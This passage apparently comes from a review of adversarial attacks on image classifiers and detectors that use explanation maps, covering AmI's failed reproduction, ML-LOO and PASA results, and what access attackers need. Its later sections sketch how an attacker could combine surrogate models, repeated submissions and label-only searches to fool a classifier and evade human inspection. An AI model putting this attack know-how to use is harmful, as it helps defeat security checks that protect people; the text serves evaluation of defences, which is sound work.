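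A program can compare far more maps than a person can, and some early results were impressive. One detector, AmI, uses the internal features of a face recognition network instead of a displayed map. It finds neurons that respond to eyes, noses and mouths, strengthens them, weakens the others and flags a picture if the predicted identity changes.

Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, tried to reproduce AmI's results. The original paper had reported a detection rate of 97% for attacks that add a patch to the face. Ma and Ye got 19% with the default value of β, which controls how much AmI strengthens the chosen neurons. They could match the published rates only by tuning β separately for different attacks, from 8 for patches to 19 for one type of altered glasses, but a defender doesn't know in advance which attack to tune for.

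The original test also contained only attacked pictures, so it could not reveal false alarms. Ma and Ye ran AmI on 6,705 pictures made with a strong white-box attack. With β set to 5, it flagged all 1,320 that had fooled the face classifier. But it also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 that had not fooled it, which is too many for its flags to help an inspector.

Detectors that use attribution maps have also had uneven results. *ML-LOO* (2019) describes a detector that uses simple statistics of a map, such as the spread of its values, and reports better detection than other leading methods on three image datasets. *PASA* (2024) retested a simplified version with integrated gradients. Its AUC averaged 0.90 on handwritten digits but only 0.51 and 0.61 on two CIFAR-10 networks. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random attacked picture as more suspicious than a random ordinary one,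 so guessing gives 0.5. The simplified version left out the part of ML-LOO that uses the network's middle layers, so the full method might do better.

PASA's own detector adds random noise to a picture, then measures how much the class scores and the integrated gradients map change. It averaged 0.83 on the digits and 0.80 and 0.93 on the CIFAR-10 networks. It is unclear how much the map contributes. For a single-layer network, *PASA* derives that the change in the map is proportional to the change in the output, and the two measures followed similar patterns in the experiments. The map may therefore add little information to the scores.

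These averages come from attacks that aim for any wrong label and don't try to control the map. Attacks like ADV² are a harder test for detectors that look at the map itself. PASA might still catch some of them, because a map that looks normal could still react abnormally to noise.

### Who can query the classifier and see the map?

AttaXAI needs a system that returns both scores and an explanation map for every query. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* calls this realistic and cites three review articles on explanations in work on health records, pandemics and medicine generally. These reviews are evidence that people use explanations, but not that outsiders can request them. In a hospital, for example, the doctor might see the map while the person who tampered with the scan sees neither the scores nor the map.

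The attack papers don't name a deployed service that shows maps to outsiders. *eXIAA* describes its low access requirements as far more feasible in practice, but its tests used standard pretrained networks. The one real product attacked, the Bei Ke phone app, returned no map. The most plausible attacker with access to maps may be another customer of the same software, who could query their own copy and then use the attack image elsewhere.

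Scores are easier to get. Suya and colleagues think that most real services return them for a few likely classes. QuScore needs only the probability of the true class, which is the top label until the attack succeeds, so even a service that returns only the top score returns what it needs. An attacker who wants the label "goose" is worse off, because "goose" may not appear among the top few classes until the attack has almost succeeded. In tests by Ilyas and colleagues, the median number of queries more than quadrupled when the classifier returned only its top class and score.

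If the service returns only a label, the attacker can still train a student model, as SingleADV does. If the model is in an app on the attacker's own phone, extracting its parameters and running a white-box attack might be simpler.

Another option is to make several pictures on a surrogate, each with the chosen label and map, and submit them until one works. If each picture had an independent 10% chance of working, at least one would work 41% of the time with 5 pictures and 88% of the time with 20. The real odds would be lower, because pictures from the same surrogate tend to fail on the same victims. The attacker could also use a label-only search like HopSkipJump to push a picture that narrowly fails across the decision boundary, while checking the map on the surrogate. No published work seems to test this combination, unless DBAA works this way.

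The attacker could tell from the label when to stop, but not whether the victim model's explanation map still looked normal. The attacker would also need somewhere to test attempts without inspection, because if a person inspects every submission, each failed attempt gives the inspector another chance to notice the attack.
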